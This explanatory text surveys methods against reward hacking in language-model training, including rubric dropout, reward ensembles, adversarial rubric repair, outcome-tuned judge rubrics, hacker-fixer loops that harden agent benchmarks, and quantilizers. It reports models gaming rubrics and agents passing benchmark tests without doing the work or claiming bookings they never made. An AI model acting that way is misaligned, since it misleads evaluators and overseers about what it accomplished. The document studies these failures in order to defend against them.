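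Larger differences take fewer comparisons to detect. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, about 50 independent comparisons can distinguish a 70% preference from an even split, and about 190 can distinguish a 60% preference. Several verdicts from one reader, or on one pair of stories, are not fully independent, so more comparisons are needed in those cases. Choosing the best of many versions by their reader scores would also make those scores equivalent to a reused hidden test, so a new panel would need to judge the winner.

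If readers prefer each version about half the time, the versions may be equally good, or the readers may not have noticed the difference. The designer can check whether readers notice faults by including some pairs in which one story has a deliberate fault, such as a character who forgets something learned two scenes earlier. If readers don't prefer the story without the fault, their lack of preference between the real versions is weak evidence that training did no harm.

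## Ways to keep a proxy faithful

When a score stops tracking quality, a designer can change the score, by repairing it or varying it during training, or search less hard. KL and chi-squared penalties, the geometric stopping rule and the hacking threshold all limit the search. Stronger verifiers, self-critique and outside evaluation change the scoring. The remedies below add to both groups and differ most in how much new human judgment they need.

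### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric gives a policy the same target at every step. If opening every answer with a summary satisfies "well-organized", training rewards that habit on every prompt with that criterion. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of each rubric's criteria before computing the reward, keeping at least three, and draws a new selection at every step. The judge still marks all the criteria in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

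Training must score all 16 responses to a prompt on the same selected criteria. Suppose two responses both meet criterion A and miss criterion B. If training scored the first only on A and the second only on B, the first would get 1 and the second 0, which would push the policy toward the first even though the two are equally good.

Let f be the share of criteria dropped, w_k the weight of criterion k, and δ_k the amount by which a response's mark on that criterion exceeds the average for the group. With the full rubric, the response's lead over the group is u = Σ w_k δ_k. If dropout removes each criterion independently, the lead has

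$$\text{mean } (1-f)\,u \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{variance } f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Two responses might each lead by 0.8 with every weight equal to 1, one on a single criterion and the other by 0.1 on each of eight. When f is 50%, both leads average 0.4, but the standard deviation is 0.4 for the first response and 0.14 for the second. The training signal favouring the first response is therefore much noisier.

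Dropout's average effect matters as much as its noise. On average, dropout shrinks every lead in score by the same factor, so it favours a shortcut over other behaviour exactly as much as the full rubric does, although the training step complicates this slightly by rescaling each group's scores. Dropout should therefore slow gaming without stopping it. The researchers offer the noise argument only as an intuition, but their results fit that expectation.

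They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, supplied the gold score on separate benchmarks whose rubrics shared no criteria with the training ones. These are the results for the largest model, in percent:

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Peak gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Criteria the training judge accepted and the gold judge rejected |
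|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

In science, all three runs peaked near step 200. By step 600, the gold score had fallen 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout, about a quarter less than without dropout. When the researchers extended the run without dropout and the 50% run to two full passes through the data, the 50% run stayed ahead.

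Stopping early would have helped more than dropout. At its peak, the ordinary science run scored 67.5, ten points above the late average of the best dropout run. Dropout is most useful to a designer who can't tell where the peak is, because overshooting then does less harm.

Rates between 30% and 50% worked best in most settings. At 60%, the medical score fell slightly below the ordinary run's, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. The researchers also tried the opposite approach, giving extra weight to the criteria on which a prompt's responses differed most. Their single run scored 27.0 in medicine, worse than using the unchanged rubric. They suggest this approach may concentrate training on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

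Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout because one can keep rewarding a shortcut after another is removed. If three criteria test the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, independent dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group together, so the shared requirement disappears half the time. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in all six comparisons.

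Those gains are smaller than the variation between runs in the one setting where the researchers measured it. For the 4-billion-parameter medical model, two runs with 50% independent dropout averaged 26.2 and 23.1, while the ordinary run averaged 23.2, so dropout appears to add three points in one run and nothing in the other. Block dropout's largest gain, 2.8 points, also comes from this model, and it shrinks to about 0.9 when both runs of each method are included. Every other setting had a single run. The results are consistent enough in direction to take seriously, especially in science, but the exact sizes of the gains are not reliable.

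Dropout cannot add a quality that the rubric omits. If no criterion mentions dullness, no selection of criteria will penalize it.

### Averaging several reward models

A reward ensemble trains several reward models and averages their scores. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give conditions under which this brings the trained policy closer to the one a perfect reward would produce. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the ideal result of training on a reward r is

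$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{init}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

so an error of size x in the reward multiplies an output's relative probability by e^(x/λ). If a reward model overrates ornate stories by one point, training with λ = 1 makes them 2.7 times as likely as they should be, relative to stories it scores correctly. With λ = 0.2, the factor is about 148. Small errors therefore matter much more when the penalty is weak.

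If the reward models are independent, their scores are bounded, and their errors on each output average to zero, the true reward lost by using the average of n models' scores shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of models halves the bound on the loss. The last condition is the hardest to meet for a subjective target. Suppose each model overrates ornate prose by 1 point and also makes independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging 16 models cuts the standard deviation of the random error to 0.5 but leaves the overrating at 1 point.

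Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic bias to future work. It is likely whenever the models learn from the same readers, because they would all inherit those readers' biases. A designer could make the errors less alike by training each model on labels from a different group of readers, but that multiplies the cost of the labels.

*Rubric Dropout* cites work by Coste and colleagues in which ensembles reduced reward hacking, and a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues in which, according to its title, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" it. Ensembles also require the designer to train and run every extra model. *Rubric Dropout* presents its method as an alternative that takes less compute, since each random selection of criteria acts like a different member of an ensemble.

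### Repairing a rubric before training

A designer can look for a rubric's gaps before a policy learns to exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. A rubric that checks only for "Paris" gives full marks to an answer that also puts Paris in Asia.

Their method, RubricArmor, has one model write an answer that should satisfy every criterion but fail the task. If the answer does get full marks, a second model that sees neither the criteria nor the score decides whether the alleged fault is real and serious. If so, a third model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model agrees that the other valid criteria remain. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops after three in a row without an accepted change.

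The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine sets of pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the strongest alternative and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The rubrics hardly grew, with the average number of criteria going from 4.36 to 4.66 on one group of tests.

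Writing out the bad answer was essential, apparently because trying to defeat a rubric reveals more about it than imagining what might be wrong with it. When the first model only described possible faults, accuracy fell to 71.69%, and on two of the nine sets the repaired rubrics did worse than the ones written in one attempt. Asking for answers that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate fault gave 72.80%.

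Repair added 9 to 13 points over a rubric written in one attempt on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but only about 4 on the two chat sets. This gap matters for taste because a model can check a fact more easily than it can confirm that a reply is tactless.

The researchers then trained three small models on the rubrics. RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 measures, often by narrow margins, and led on every measure that corrected for length or style. On health questions, which were not part of the training, it beat the next-best method by 0.6 to 1.5 points. GPT-4.1 judged all of these tests, with no human readers. The study did not track a gold score during training, so it shows that repaired rubrics led to better final scores but not that they prevented the gold score's usual rise and fall.

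Yang and colleagues name two drawbacks. Every rubric takes several rounds of model calls, and any mistake by the model that confirms faults enters the rubric. A model biased against long sentences could therefore turn that bias into a rule.

### Repairing a rubric during training

Anyone who repairs a proxy before training has to guess what the policy will do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* instead adds criteria during training. The model o3-mini compares the policy's responses with reference responses, eight pairs at a time, and writes new criteria from the differences. Two versions of this method did better than training on either fixed, human-written rubrics or a judge's single overall score. The test rubrics were fixed and contained none of the new criteria, so the policies did not score well merely by meeting criteria written for them.

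This method works from the policy's real behaviour, so it can detect a fault only after the policy has begun to produce it. By then, training may have rewarded the fault for many steps. RubricArmor can act earlier but may guard against faults that never appear. Designers can use both, and Yang and colleagues describe them as complementary.

Changing the rubric also makes training scores hard to compare. If stories score 0.8 in March and 0.7 in April, either the stories got worse or the rubric got stricter. A designer who updates the rubric needs a fixed basis for comparison, which regrading old stories under the new rubric would provide.

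### Tuning a rubric on real outcomes

When an outcome eventually becomes known, a designer can use it to correct the rubric. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents in simulated customer service. The simulator's database shows whether the agent changed the booking or issued the refund. A judge that reads only the conversation may be fooled by an agent that politely confirms a booking it never made.

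The researchers first had a judge apply a generic rubric to 85 records with known outcomes. A model read the cases the judge got wrong and rewrote the rubric to describe what the judge should have noticed, such as an unverified order. They froze the version that agreed best with the outcomes of 26 other records. From then on, the judge worked without access to outcomes.

On 62 new records, 52 of which were failures, the generic rubric passed 9 failures and the tuned one passed 6, which is a third fewer, although the paper says "about half". Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.4%, which was not statistically significant. The paper treats the drop in false passes as a separate and more important result, but both changes come from the same three records, the only ones on which the rubrics disagreed. Three disagreements would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance. On a second task, online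 shopping, false passes fell from 23 to 22 out of 47.

Each rubric passed only 2 of the 10 successful records, partly because the judge was a small model with 7 billion parameters. A judge that failed every agent would have no false passes, so comparing the rubrics' false passes is informative here only because both passed the same number of real successes. The method is sensible, but this test was too small to establish how much it helps.

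### Attack and repair for test environments

Automatic tests need repair too. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 command-line tasks for agents. In 323 of them (16%), frontier models found ways to pass the tests without doing the work.

One repair loop uses three agents. The first tries to pass a test without solving the task, the second changes the test to block whatever worked, and the third attempts the task honestly to confirm that the changed test still accepts a real solution. The first agent can read the test's code, an advantage that later attackers won't have. Tasks that use the same testing software share repairs.

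The loop ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers then set stronger models against the repaired tests:

| Benchmark and attacker | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro given published methods | 62% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro given published methods | 50% | 39% |

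A weaker model with more information can therefore protect a test against a stronger model. The KernelBench tasks share one checker, so the loop could put everything it learned into that checker. Terminal Bench tasks differ much more from one another, and people devised the published attacks on them, including some that the agents in the loop did not find.

A self-improving loop makes many attempts, so the rate per attempt understates the remaining risk. With three attempts at each of the 77 Terminal Bench tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 56% of the original tests and 30% of the repaired ones at least once.

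Repair can also make a test reject good work. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the repaired test compared an agent's calculation with a reference and so rejected valid solutions that had set up the problem differently. On KernelBench, the researchers had replaced the honest agent with a single reference solution to save money, and the final tests rejected every honest attempt by both Gemini and Claude. A further repair loosened two defences and brought acceptance back to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Claude, without letting any attacks through.

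Repairing a writing rubric carries the same danger. After readers complain about ornate prose, a designer might add a criterion that penalizes every long metaphor, including the good ones. To guard against this, the designer could collect stories that readers loved, in many styles, and require every revised rubric to still score them highly. These stories would serve the same purpose as the honest agent. If they were all in one style, the check would fail in the same way as the single reference solution.

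### Sampling from the top instead of maximizing

In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting the search for high-scoring actions. A maximizer picks the plan with the highest score, however strange. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with a system that must make money on the stock market and whose score ignores whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts with a distribution of actions that people already trust, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

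Keeping only the top tenth can make an action at most ten times as likely as it was before. In general, for any cost c that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[c]$$

If one in 10,000 replies from a trusted group of advisers does serious harm, with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss per reply is 0.1.

| Selection | Highest possible chance of harm | Highest possible expected cost |
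|---|---|---|
| Any reply at random | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 1% | 10 |
| Random choice from the top 0.01% | 100% | 1,000 |

The bound holds however wrong the score is, and it requires no assumption about tails, correlations or angles. But the designer has to know how often the trusted distribution causes harm, which is hard to measure for rare disasters. The method also reduces performance, because the quantilizer passes up the very best actions along with the very worst. As *explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, points out, the designer can adjust the fraction to be more or less cautious.

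Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, which reinforcement learning does not have built in. Best-of-n can select an output only if one of the n draws produced it, so no output becomes more than n times as likely. Choosing the best of 16 replies from the same advisers would raise the chance of serious harm to at most 0.16%.

A loop can lose the guarantee if it treats the outputs selected in each round as the next trusted distribution. If each round keeps the top 10%, the bound grows tenfold each time, so after three rounds the advisers' one-in-10,000 harm could occur in one reply out of ten. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to measure every round against the original distribution.

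The bound is also nearly useless against common faults. If 30% of trusted stories are dull, every story chosen from the top 10% could be dull without violating the bound. Quantilizers protect against rare disasters, while bad taste usually causes mild faults in many outputs. They are better suited to advice, where one reply in thousands might do lasting damage, than to fiction.

### What each remedy asks of people

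| Remedy | New human judgment needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | None | Slows the decline without stopping it |
| Reward ensemble | None, or separate labels for each model to make their errors differ | Several models to train and run |
| Repair before training | None, but a model decides what counts as a fault | Several rounds of model calls for each rubric |
| Repair during training | None, but a model writes the new criteria | Scores stop being comparable over time |
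| Outcome-tuned rubric | About 110 known outcomes in the one experiment | Needs outcomes that someone can observe |
| Attack and repair of tests | None | Rejects some honest work |
| Quantilizer | A trusted distribution and an estimate of its harms | Gives up the highest scores |

Most of these methods take little effort because they use no new information about what people want. They can be enough when a judge misapplies a rubric, but not when the rubric leaves something out. In that case, dropout and ensembles make training less sensitive to quirks in the score, and automatic repair fills only the gaps that another model can detect.

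When the target is taste, the tuning method can use readers' considered verdicts instead of outcomes, since no database will ever show that a story was good. Each verdict takes far more work to obtain than a database check. If ten readers judged each of 110 stories, the designer would need 1,100 readings, and a six-to-four split on a story would be weak evidence of which way to correct the rubric. The verdicts would also become outdated as the policy began to write differently.

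The repair methods use readers' time more efficiently. Measuring a slight preference between two versions takes hundreds of comparisons, but a reader can find a common fault by reading far fewer stories. If one in five of the highest-scoring stories has a fault, a reader who reads 20 of them has about a 99% chance of finding it. If only one in 50 has the fault, the chance is about a third. A model can write the high-scoring stories, propose a new criterion and confirm that it lowers the right scores. The reader only has to decide whether a story is bad, because a model can't be trusted to do that.

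Models can do more of that work for some faults than for others. A model can check whether a character knows something nobody has told her, and RubricArmor's results suggest that repair works best on errors of that kind. Readers have to judge whether a joke has gone stale or an ending feels earned. Their judgments may not fit into a criterion, because a reader can be right that a story is lifeless without being able to say what would fix it. The designer can still reject the new version and go back to an earlier one without changing the rubric.
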